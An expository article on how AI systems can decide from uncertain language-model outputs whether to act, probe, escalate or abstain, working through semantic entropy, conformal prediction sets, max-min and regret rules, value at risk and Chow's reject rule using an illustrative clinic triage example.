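# When a set of plausible meanings supports an answer, and when an AI system should abstain or escalate

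## From model outputs to a set of plausible states

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes sentences by repeating this step. Systems built on such models now answer medical questions, sort mail and delete files. Often the text they are given doesn't show which of several situations they are dealing with. The request may have two readings, for example, or the record behind it may be out of date. If one response is good enough in all of these situations, the system can go ahead. Otherwise it has to find out more, hand the case to someone else or do nothing. Telling these cases apart requires some terms from decision theory and statistics, and a way to get from a model's words to the situations they are about.

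Suppose an AI assistant at a clinic reads patients' messages before staff do. A patient writes that they have felt dizzy and sick since getting up this morning. The message may describe an emergency such as a stroke (s1), a side effect of a drug (s2), or something harmless such as a skipped breakfast (s3). The assistant can call an ambulance, book a same-day appointment, send self-care advice or hand the message to a nurse.

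### Words and states

When the assistant asks its language model what should happen next, the model assigns probabilities to phrases. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which one prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review", 0.15 for "immediate escalation" and 0.40 for "routine follow-up". If the prompt is reworded without changing any fact about the patient, the probabilities might become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The two urgent phrases total 0.60 in both cases, but under the second wording "routine follow-up" ties for the most probable single phrase. A system that acted on the top phrase could therefore delay an urgent patient's care because the probability was split differently between two phrases with the same meaning.

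The decision depends on the *semantic state*, which is one of the alternatives that matter for the decision, however it is worded. Dixon has the designer declare the states in advance and assign each phrase to one of them, or to a separate category if it fits none. That category keeps irrelevant or unclear replies from counting as evidence for a declared state. Even after this grouping, 0.60 describes only language. Finding out whether the patient has a 60% chance of needing urgent care requires a comparison with cases whose true state is known. In the illustration, that comparison might change 0.60 to 0.51.

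### Grouping answers by meaning

Dixon's states come from a list drawn up beforehand. Open-ended questions have no such list, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, instead grouped the model's own answers by meaning. Their method samples several answers to one question, and a second, much smaller model checks whether two answers imply each other. If they do, they go into the same group. The check includes the question because "Paris" alone implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

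The probability of a meaning c is then the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in its group, and the *semantic entropy* is

−Σ p(c) ln p(c),

with the sum running over meanings. It is zero when all the probability sits on one meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Say a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counted as three separate strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Counted as two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they have an entropy of 0.33, which is a much better picture of a model that is hardly in doubt. The grouping makes mistakes of its own: when Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the automatic check was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

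Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the idea on 30 combinations of tasks and models, though newer models have since overtaken all those they used. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings. Because it measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

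In one of the failures, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted two meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable. These can be grouped as one answer in a quiz, but not for a lawyer working out whether a deadline has passed. So no dictionary of meanings can fix the groups for every use, because how fine they should be depends on the decision at hand.

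*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) turns that into a rule for software agents that act on stored memories. It describes each possible situation by the list of actions that would be safe in it, and merges any two situations with identical lists. This loses no information about which actions are safe. Dizziness from a blood-pressure tablet and dizziness from an antibiotic are different diagnoses, but if every available response works equally well for both, the clinic can likewise use the single state s2 for both.

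### When an open question settles the action

The *plausible set* contains the semantic states that the system has not ruled out in a given case. A *robust answer* is an answer or action that meets a stated standard in every state in that set. To apply this definition, the clinic needs to score how good each action would be in each state. These scores are called utilities, and higher is better. The values below are made up for illustration.

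| Action | s1: emergency | s2: drug side effect | s3: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Same-day appointment | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Self-care advice | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Hand over to a nurse | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the standard is 7, one point above the 6 that a handover to a nurse scores in every state. If the patient's replies to a short checklist have ruled out an emergency (s1), the remaining states are {s2, s3}. The assistant can then choose the appointment without knowing whether a drug is to blame, because the appointment scores 9 in one state and 7 in the other. If s1 is still plausible, acting alone is no longer supported, because the appointment scores 4 in s1 and no other action scores at least 7 in all three states.

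Being sure of the state is therefore different from being sure of the action, and neither the number of open states nor their entropy distinguishes the two. The sets {s2, s3} and {s1, s3} each have two members and, with even odds, an entropy of 0.69, but the first supports an appointment while the second supports only a handover.

Whether an answer counts as robust depends largely on the standard it must meet. In s3, where the patient merely skipped breakfast, booking the appointment scores 3 points lower than self-care advice, the best response. A clinic that required the best possible action in every open state would find no robust answer even in {s2, s3}. Decision theory addresses how to choose when no action meets the standard in every state, and how much weight to give the worst case.

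When no answer is robust, the system can probe, escalate or abstain. A *probe* is a cheap, low-risk step, such as a question or a lookup, that may shrink the plausible set. To *escalate* is to hand the case to a person or a stronger system that then decides it. To *abstain* is to give no answer and take no action. Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as refusal to answer but counts hedged replies as a partial form. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) lets it include deferring to a human. The distinction matters in a clinic, where getting no answer is very different from being referred to a nurse. Simeone also makes the useful suggestion of treating these moves as actions with their own utilities. The table does this for the handover, assuming for simplicity that the nurse is equally good in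 every state.

The table can also guide the choice of probe. With all three states open, asking about slurred speech or weakness on one side is more useful than asking whether the patient has started a new drug. The answer about the drug would help to separate s2 from s3, but s1 would still be open and would still block the appointment. Akewar and Ranjan rank probes on this principle, by how far each is likely to remove the states that block an action, relative to its cost. Before an agent deletes a supposedly temporary folder, they would have it check whether the folder has since become a shared one, rather than ask a general "are you sure?" that might settle nothing.

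Current models handle tasks where they should step in, by asking a question or proposing a change, much better than tasks where they already have enough information to act. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,320 tasks with computable right answers. In one example, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the model should ask. If no apartment fits the budget and the commute, knowing the preference won't help, and the model should propose loosening a constraint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 321 decisions wrong or returned them in unreadable form, and 303 of those were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. For Claude 5 Sonnet, the figure was 468 out of 551. The prompts were partly responsible.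 On a separate set of paired tasks, where one task called for acting and the other for stepping in, specifying what the response had to contain raised the share of pairs that Astra got entirely right from 76.67% to 98.33%.

### Why a state stays open

A probe works only if it fits the reason for the doubt. An *ambiguous request* has several legitimate readings, so the system should ask the person who made it which one they meant. For example, the benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses the instruction "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving emails, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists.

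In cases of *missing evidence*, the question is clear and the facts that would settle it exist, but the system does not have them. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) describes a patient who has been tired for two months and seems to lack iron. Further blood tests may reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune disease that keeps the body from absorbing iron properly. Asking the patient what they meant by "tired" would not show whether they have it.

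A *gap in the model's knowledge* can remain even when the request is clear and the evidence is complete. For example, the clinic message might name the tablet, but the model might never have learned that this tablet causes dizziness. A drug reference or a better-informed system would help. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) match remedies to causes in a similar way. They suggest clarifying an ambiguous prompt, and retrieving documents or adding training data to fill a knowledge gap. They also add a third cause, the randomness in how a model picks its words. One model named the right voice actor for a cartoon character when it always picked the most likely word, but sometimes named the wrong one when it picked words by random draw.

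These distinctions are hard to measure. When a model gives the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first movie, the cause could be a gap in its knowledge or the ambiguity of "first movie", which might mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. Taparia and colleagues warn that the causes overlap, and their own measure of knowledge gaps did no better than chance at predicting wrong answers to trivia questions. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models represent the kinds of doubt differently. It compared a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts and found separate directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence. However, its "incompleteness" category includes both missing information, which might require a doctor to order a blood test, and missing knowledge, which might require the doctor to consult a textbook.

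A model's knowledge also affects whether the other two problems are detected. "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three defensible answers, one for each branch of government. A model that has learned only "Pretoria" will give that answer every time, so its answers will have zero entropy. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes a question's ambiguity in the world from the part of that ambiguity a given model can produce, and finds that even the strongest model tested fell well short of producing the full range of valid answers. Whether evidence is sufficient also depends on the model. Li, Shung and Stadie measure sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly from the evidence, so the same patient file can be enough for one model but not for another.

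A model that detects a problem may still not respond to it sensibly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could label a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given the question. They asked even less often when they were also given retrieved documents.

### Sets with known coverage

A robust answer is guaranteed to meet its standard if the plausible set contains the true state, but not otherwise. The probability that the set contains the true state is its *coverage*. When a model just writes down a list of possibilities, the coverage of that list is unknown.

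*Split conformal prediction* builds sets of states with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the true one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method. The developer holds back some labelled cases, perhaps 500, from training to serve as *calibration cases*. Each gets a score for how badly the model's output fits the true state. The developer picks a *risk level α*, say 10%, and finds the score that about 90% of the calibration cases do not exceed, with a small correction for their number. For a new message, the assistant keeps every state whose score is no higher than this threshold. If new messages come from the same source as the calibration cases, the set will contain the true state at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's own probabilities are.

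If a model's scores are close to noise, the guarantee still holds, but the sets have to be large to reach 90%. The clinic's assistant would then keep all three states for most messages and pass nearly everything to the nurse, so it would be of little use.

The 90% is also an average over cases. Simeone distinguishes it from the stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for each observation, which conformal prediction does not provide. If 4 messages in 100 were emergencies, a procedure that always left out s1 but was otherwise perfect would have 96% coverage while missing every patient who needed an ambulance.

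Finally, conformal prediction can only select from the candidates it is given. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) applies it to groups of sampled answers and shows that coverage can never exceed the share of questions for which the right answer appeared in the samples. If that share is 40%, no threshold can achieve 90% coverage. Akewar and Ranjan account for this risk separately with the *missing-state probability β*, the chance that the true state was never among the candidates. The clinic's list of s1, s2 and s3 omits a slowly developing illness that is neither an emergency, nor a side effect, nor harmless, so no set the assistant forms from that list can include it.

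## Mathematical arguments: choosing when only a set of states is given

Suppose the clinic's assistant has a plausible set for the dizzy patient's message but no probabilities for the states in it. It can still choose an action using only the set and the table of utilities. Decision theory has several rules for this, and some of them have guarantees that depend only on the set's coverage.

### Three rules

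The simplest rule, *unanimity*, is to act only on a robust answer, meaning one that meets the standard in every state of the plausible set. Akewar and Ranjan build SafeCommit on this rule.

*Max-min* needs no standard. For each action a, find the lowest utility u(a, s) over the states s in the plausible set C. Then pick the action whose lowest utility is highest:

max over a of [ min over s in C of u(a, s) ].

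*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) traces this worst-case approach to a 1950 work by the statistician Abraham Wald.

*Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret across all the states is smallest. An action's regret in a state is the number of points it scores below the best action in that state. For example, booking the appointment has a regret of 3 in s3, because it scores 7 there and self-care advice scores 10.

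The clinic's table already treats a handover as an action with its own utility, and Simeone describes two ways to score it. One gives the system a penalty each time, and the other credits it with the utility of whatever the person then does. The second suits the clinic, which cares about how its patients fare. The nurse's 6 points are therefore the utility of the nurse's eventual decision, minus points for the delay and the nurse's time. The table also needs a row for abstaining, so suppose an unanswered message scores 0 in an emergency, 3 for a drug side effect and 8 for something harmless.

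| Action | Worst utility in {s2, s3} | Worst utility in {s1, s2, s3} | Largest regret in {s2, s3} | Largest regret in {s1, s2, s3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Same-day appointment | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Self-care advice | 2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Hand over to a nurse | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| No reply | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Once the checklist has ruled out an emergency, all three rules select the appointment. It meets the standard of 7 and has the best worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret. If s1 is still possible, the case goes to the nurse under unanimity. Max-min and minimax regret also select referral to the nurse, which has a worst score of 6 and a maximum regret of 4.

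The result depends heavily on the scores for the fallback. Silence does badly here because an unanswered emergency scores 0. A handover also does badly if nobody picks it up in time. If the nurses are so busy that the handover's score in an emergency drops from 6 to 2, max-min and minimax regret both select the appointment instead, even when s1 is still possible. Under unanimity, the system still passes the case to the nurse, because the standard applies only to what the system does alone. A clinic using unanimity therefore has to check separately that its fallback works.

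Unanimity and max-min are otherwise closely related. If any action reaches 7 in every open state, the max-min action does too, since its worst case is at least as good. So the clinic could apply unanimity by using max-min to choose among the actions other than a handover, then taking the chosen action only if its worst case is at least 7. When several actions pass, Akewar and Ranjan pick the one with the highest reward after a penalty for severe side effects. This is harmless because every candidate has already met the standard.

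Max-min and minimax regret can disagree when one of the open states is bad whatever the system does. Suppose the open states are s2 and a new state s4, an illness that the clinic can do little about. In s4 the nurse scores 3, the appointment scores 2 and nothing else scores more than 2. Max-min picks the nurse, whose worst score is 3, against 2 for the appointment. Minimax regret picks the appointment, which is never more than 1 point short of the best action, while the nurse is 3 points short in s2. Minimax regret looks more sensible here, because choosing the nurse gives up 3 points in s2, where treatment works, to gain 1 point in s4, where it hardly helps.

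But with minimax regret, adding an action that isn't chosen can change the choice between two others. Suppose the clinic adds a specialist referral that scores 9 in s4 and 0 in s2. The appointment now falls 7 points short of the best score in s4 and the nurse only 6, so the rule switches from the appointment to the nurse. It doesn't choose the referral, whose regret in s2 is 9. This could be a nuisance for agents that draw up a new list of candidate actions for every case, since a strange suggestion from the language model could change the decision without being a serious option.

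### From coverage to a bound on unsafe actions

Unanimity turns coverage into a limit on harm. Call an action unsafe if it misses the standard in the true state S, and suppose the plausible set C contains S with probability at least 1−α. The proof takes three steps:

1. The system acts alone only if its action meets the standard in every state in C.
2. If S is in C, the action therefore meets the standard in S.
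3. An unsafe action can occur only when S is outside C, so P(unsafe action) ≤ P(S not in C) ≤ α.

The argument needs no probabilities for the states inside the set, and it holds however the language model works. It does assume that the utilities correctly reflect which actions meet the standard in which states. If the table gave the appointment 9 points in a state where it actually does harm, the coverage would not protect against that error.

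The coverage must also hold when the system acts. An assistant might form a set, ask a question, form a second set, ask another question and form a third, stopping to act as soon as some action passes. If each set has a 5% chance of missing the true state, the chance that at least one of the three misses it could be as high as 15%. Akewar and Ranjan avoid the problem by assuming coverage for whichever set the system stops at, which is a stronger assumption than coverage at each step separately.

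The bound applies to the *overall error rate*, which is the number of wrong answers the system itself gives divided by the total number of cases, including those it hands over. If the assistant handles 20% of messages alone and α is 5%, up to a quarter of the messages it handles could go wrong without breaking the guarantee. The share of wrong answers among the cases it chose to answer is its *selective risk*.

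The true state may also be missing from the list of candidates, which happens with probability β. If it is on the list, the filter that forms the plausible set discards it with probability at most α. Adding the two routes to failure gives

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1−β)α ≤ α + β.

With α at 5% and β at 3%, the first bound is 7.85% and the simpler one is 8%. Cutting α to 1% lowers the first bound to 3.97%, but no choice of α can bring it below 3%. A clinic with an incomplete list of illnesses therefore gains little from a stricter filter and should expand the list instead. The bound can overstate the risk because it counts every omitted state as a failure. An appointment might still serve a patient who has the slowly developing illness missing from the clinic's list.

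### Merging states that permit the same actions

SafeCommit merges states that permit the same actions, which doesn't change the decision under unanimity. An action permitted in one of the merged states is permitted in all of them, so it is enough to check one state from each group. Merging also can't reduce coverage, because if the original set contained the true state, the merged set contains its group.

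How to group states depends on the available actions. If the clinic starts telling some patients to skip their next blood-pressure tablet, the state s2 can no longer include both dizziness caused by that tablet and dizziness caused by an antibiotic.

Max-min and minimax regret use the actual scores, so two states are interchangeable under these rules only if every action has the same utility in both. An ambulance might be the only permitted action for both a stroke and a heart attack. But if the appointment scored 4 in one state and 0 in the other, dropping the state where it scored 0 would make the appointment look better than it is.

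Akewar and Ranjan filter out implausible states before merging the rest, which preserves the bound. When the filter works by probability, there is a good case for merging first. A 2% cutoff would remove ten emergencies with a probability of 1% each, but if they were first merged into a single "emergency" state, that state would have a probability of 10% and stay in the set.

### What the max-min action secures

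The three-step proof also works for max-min if the action's own worst case replaces the fixed standard. The appointment's worst case on {s2, s3} is 7. If sets formed this way contain the true state at least 95% of the time, the appointment will score 7 or more at least 95% of the time.

The name for this kind of guaranteed level is *value at risk*, a term from finance. The value at risk of an action a at level α is the largest number v for which

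P(u(a, S) ≥ v) ≥ 1−α.

An agent that maximizes value at risk seeks the highest utility it can count on with probability 1−α, and ignores how bad the outcomes are in the remaining cases. If a set contains the true state with probability at least 1−α, the max-min action on that set has a value at risk at least as high as its worst-case utility on the set.

Simeone gives a short proof that reducing a whole probability distribution to a well-chosen set loses nothing this agent needs. The set contains all the states in which the action with the highest value at risk, v, scores at least v. By the definition of v, these states have a total probability of at least 1−α, so the set has the required coverage. The action's worst case on this set is at least v, and no other action can do better, because a worst case above v would mean a value at risk above v. The max-min rule on this set therefore finds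 the best action for this agent.

A badly chosen set can lower utility even if its coverage is the same. For example, a patient might have a 5% probability of being in s1, 5% of being in s2 and 90% of being in s3. The sets {s1, s3} and {s2, s3} then both have 95% coverage. The best worst-case utility is 6 for {s1, s3}, from the nurse, and 7 for {s2, s3}, from the appointment. An agent that maximizes value at risk would use {s2, s3}, so the ideal set for this aim leaves out s1, the emergency.

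Simeone's proof assumes that coverage holds for each observation. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had already proved matching results for coverage averaged over cases, which is what conformal prediction provides. They also showed that if a decision maker sees only the sets and α is below 0.5, max-min gives the best guarantee against the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage.

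Andrews and Chen (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Certified Decisions* for the confidence sets used in economics. They pair each recommended action with an upper bound on its loss that holds with probability at least 1−α. They prove that any such pair can be matched or improved on by making a worst-case choice over some confidence set. The loss can also be regret, so the guarantee extends to minimax regret. On {s2, s3}, the appointment comes within 3 points of the best possible action with probability at least 1−α.

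One of their applications is choosing which language model should answer a query, given noisy estimates of how good each model is. In some cases the best guarantee came from a model with a lower estimated payoff, because its estimate was more precise.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration, which designs the sets around the utilities and then uses max-min to choose an action for each set.

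1. Start with any model that gives each state a probability. Say it gives the dizzy patient 0.05 for s1, 0.55 for s2 and 0.40 for s3.
2. For each possible level of coverage t, find the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t, according to the model. Self-care advice secures 10 points at t = 0.40, by counting on s3. The appointment secures 9 at t = 0.55, by counting on s2, and 7 at t = 0.95, by counting on s2 and s3. At t = 1, the best is the nurse's 6.
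3. Decide how much coverage this patient should get. The algorithm adds λt to each utility and picks the level with the highest total. The number λ is the same for every patient and works as a reward for coverage. With λ = 10 the totals are 14, 14.5, 16.5 and 16, so the choice is t = 0.95.
4. Form the set of states in which the chosen action reaches its promised utility. Here that is {s2, s3}.
5. Use calibration cases to find the smallest λ for which the sets contain the true state in at least a share 1−α of cases. The new patient's true state is unknown, so the algorithm repeats this step for each candidate state as if it were the true one. It keeps the candidate if the resulting set contains it.
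6. Take the max-min action on the final set, and report its worst-case utility as the guaranteed level.

Because λ is the same for every patient, the algorithm can leave out states for the patients where doing so gains the most utility for the least coverage lost. Suppose λ is still 10 and a second patient's probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Dropping the emergency would again gain 1 point, but it would lose 20 percentage points of coverage rather than 5. The best total is 16, which comes from choosing the nurse and keeping all three states.

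As with ordinary conformal prediction, a poor model does not break the guarantee, but it lowers the utility that the algorithm can promise.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from four groups of patients. They fine-tuned an image classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. They used these utilities, drawn up with AI assistance:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
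|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Ordering more tests plays the same role here as the nurse in the clinic. It has the best worst case whenever two or more conditions are possible, so max-min selects treatment or sending the patient home only when one condition remains.

The main baseline calibrated the classifier's probabilities and then maximized expected utility. It had the highest average utility, but it chose "no action" for over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. The utilities explain much of the difference. If an X-ray has a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of showing COVID-19, "no action" has an expected utility of 6 and "more tests" has 5.6. Maximizing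 expected utility therefore selects "no action", while max-min selects "more tests".

The method also gave better worst-case utilities at every α than three ways of applying max-min to standard conformal sets. This result is good evidence for designing the set around the decision, at least when the utilities are known in advance.

A second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film scored its rating minus 3, and not recommending it scored 0. With α = 0.05, Risk-Averse Calibration made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility maximizer did, but its average utility was 15% lower. That may be a bad trade for film recommendations, since a disappointing film does little harm, but it would look much better in the clinic.

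### Why expected utility needs probabilities

An expected-utility maximizer weights each score by the probability of its state, but a set of states alone doesn't include those probabilities. Suppose the plausible set is {s2, s3} and s2 has probability q. The appointment's expected utility is 9q + 7(1−q), and that of self-care advice is 2q + 10(1−q), so the appointment is better only if q is above 0.3. Max-min selects the appointment whatever q is, because the appointment's lowest score is 7, while self-care would score 2 if a drug were to blame.

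A drawback of working with sets is that they leave out how likely each state is. If 9 in 10 patients with this plausible set had only skipped breakfast, self-care advice would average 9.2 points and the appointment 7.2. A clinic with thousands of such patients would do better on average by using the probabilities, as long as they were accurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky".

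Probabilities are accurate enough for this purpose if they are *calibrated*, meaning that among all the cases where the model gives a particular set of probabilities, the states occur with those frequencies. Kiyani and colleagues note that an agent with only calibrated probabilities to go on maximizes its expected utility by treating them as true. Full calibration is hard to achieve, but *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a more achievable version, tailored to the decisions that people will make with the forecasts, is enough. With this version, called decision calibration, maximizing expected utility is also the best policy in the worst case.

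A model can be well calibrated without being informative. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores the observation and always reports the overall frequencies. If 4% of all messages are emergencies, a model that assigned every message a 4% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated on that point but useless for identifying which patients need an ambulance.

### When a far-fetched state blocks every action

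The most obvious objection to all these set-based rules is that they give a one-in-a-million state the same weight as a likely one. With s1 in the set, no action in the clinic passes the unanimity test, whether the probability of an emergency is 50% or 0.0001%. A language model can generate a frightening explanation for almost any symptom, so an assistant that kept every such explanation in its set would send almost every message to the nurse.

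The risk level α is the main defence, because it lets the system leave some states out. Take the patient whose probabilities are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, and suppose these are correct. With α = 0.05, the system may drop states with a total probability of up to 5%, so it can drop s1 and book the appointment, which secures 7 points with 95% probability. With α = 0.01, it has to keep all three states, so the case goes to the nurse, who secures 6. Only α differs between the two cases, so α determines who handles the message.

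Because α limits the total probability of the dropped states, it doesn't help against many far-fetched states. A hundred states with a probability of 0.1% each add up to 10%, so a system with α = 0.05 could drop only half of them, and the rest could still block every action.

A better action may then solve the problem without removing any states. The assistant could book the appointment and also tell the patient to call an ambulance at once if their speech slurs or one side of their body goes weak. If that scored 7 in s1, 9 in s2 and 7 in s3, it would pass the unanimity test without the clinic having to decide whether a stroke was far-fetched.

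### Choosing α when the dropped state is a catastrophe

Dropping s1 seems reasonable partly because the appointment still scores 4 in an emergency. Suppose the appointment instead scored −1,000 in an emergency because patients with strokes died waiting for it. With α = 0.05, its value at risk would still be 7, and the max-min rule on {s2, s3} would still choose it. Once s1 is outside the set, its utilities have no effect on the decision. An expected-utility maximizer with the same probabilities would calculate an average of about −42 for the appointment and choose the nurse. It would choose the nurse whenever the appointment's score in an emergency was below −35.

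Andrews and Chen's results show how the problem affects average losses. If each action's loss is 10 minus its utility, a handover loses 4 points. Suppose the system acts alone only when the guaranteed bound on its loss is 4 or less, with α = 0.05. If no outcome can lose more than 10 points, the average loss is at most 4 + 0.05 × (10 − 4) = 4.3, barely worse than handing everything over. If the worst outcome loses 1,000 points, the limit rises to 53.8.

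Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, build this concern into the choice of action. They consider every distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1−α and find the highest average loss that any of them allows. Let L_in be an action's largest loss inside the set and L_out its largest loss outside it. The result is

L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in).

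For the appointment with α = 0.05 and the original utilities, this is 3 + 0.05 × (6 − 3) = 3.15. The nurse's loss is 4 in every state, so the appointment is still better. Rearranging the formula shows that the appointment beats the nurse only if α is below (4 − 3) / (L_out − 3). That limit is one third when an appointment in an emergency loses 6 points, and about 0.1% when it loses 1,000. The clinic can therefore choose α by dividing the points it gains by acting instead of handing over by the extra loss if the worst omitted state is true.

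Wang and Dobriban tested this on the same X-ray task. With losses based on the original utilities, their method had slightly higher average losses than Risk-Averse Calibration but made fewer of the worst mistakes. They then multiplied the losses for serious mismatches by ten, so that taking no action for a patient with COVID-19 lost 100 points instead of 10. The average losses of Risk-Averse Calibration then rose sharply as α grew, while Wang and Dobriban's method stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. In a simplified driving task based on road images, the losses of Risk-Averse Calibration began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

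Another option is to replace value at risk with *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. For the dizzy patient with α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes are exactly the emergencies. The appointment loses 6 points in them and the nurse loses 4, so minimizing conditional value at risk means choosing the nurse, whereas minimizing value at risk at the same α meant choosing the appointment.

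*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares the two measures on a wireless communication problem in which a base station has to aim a beam at a phone without knowing its exact direction. The estimated direction was off by 3 degrees to one side or the other, and α was 0.3. While both sides had probabilities below 70%, both policies aimed the beam near the middle. Once one side reached 70%, the value-at-risk policy abruptly turned the beam all the way to that side. The other policy shifted the beam gradually and kept some protection in case the phone was on the less likely side.

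In a more realistic simulation of a Munich street scene, the target was an average loss of at most 0.25 over the worst 20% of outcomes. The value-at-risk policy missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, while the policy designed for it never missed it. The value-at-risk policy was designed for a different goal, so its failures are unsurprising, but they show that a valid coverage guarantee can leave the worst outcomes uncontrolled.

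The conference version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* suggests plotting safety against utility at several values of α and choosing the value that balances them suitably. That should work for mistakes that are common in the test data. But a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 cases may never show up there, so a calculation based on the size of the loss is safer for rare disasters.

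Even a well-chosen α limits only the average error rate, so the errors can all fall on one action. If the assistant sent self-care advice in 5% of cases and was wrong every time, it could still satisfy a 5% limit on its overall error rate. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases where the system takes it. This is hard because changing the sets changes which cases lead to which action, and those cases then need calibrating again. Their method gives each action its own threshold. It can be overcautious and sometimes choose a safe default where a specialized action would have been fine.

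Even with a guarantee for each action, the assistant can miss many emergencies and stay within its limit, because emergencies are rare. To prevent this, the clinic would need to require coverage among the true emergencies alone, a kind of guarantee that Kiyani and colleagues left for future work.

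## Mathematical arguments: choosing when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Unlike a plausible set, a single probability distribution shows how likely each state is, but it is often more precise than the evidence justifies. When two good models give the same patient very different chances of an emergency, the clinic's assistant has only partial information about the probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and the choice of rule can determine whether a nurse sees the message. In the simplest case, the clinic trusts a single distribution completely.

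### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for that case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting the case costs c, whether that means abstaining or handing it over. If the most probable state has probability m, answering has an expected loss of 1−m. The system should therefore answer only if 1−m is below c, or

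m > 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the assistant names a state only if its probability is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the two options have the same expected loss, so the assistant can choose either.

The rule extends to any table of losses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the lowest expected loss of any answer with the loss from rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets c vary from case to case, so the clinic could use a higher c at night, when a handover means waking someone.

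Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose raising c from 0.10 to 0.11 lets the assistant answer another 2% of all messages. Each of those answers has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so the overall error rate rises by 0.20 to 0.22 percentage points. Adding up these increases from c = 0 gives the overall error rate without any labelled cases.

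All of this depends on the probabilities being right. If a model reports 92% where the true frequency is 80%, the assistant with c = 0.1 will answer at an expected loss of 0.20, when the loss from rejecting would have been 0.10. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The clinic could require 99% for "harmless" and only 80% for "emergency". This works well if the model is reliably overconfident about one state, but not if the clinic doesn't know whether the estimates for a particular patient are too high or too low.

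### From one distribution to a credal set

In the dizzy patient example, the probabilities are p = (0.05, 0.55, 0.40) for an emergency (s1), a drug side effect (s2) and something harmless (s3). Suppose a second model, trained at another clinic, gives r = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and nobody knows which clinic's patients this one resembles. With losses again equal to 10 minus utility, handing over to the nurse has a loss of 4. Under p, the appointment has an expected loss of 2.05, so Chow's rule selects it. Under r, the emergency call has an expected loss of 3, so Chow's rule selects that instead. Neither model would lead to a handover, even though they disagree about whether the patient needs an ambulance.

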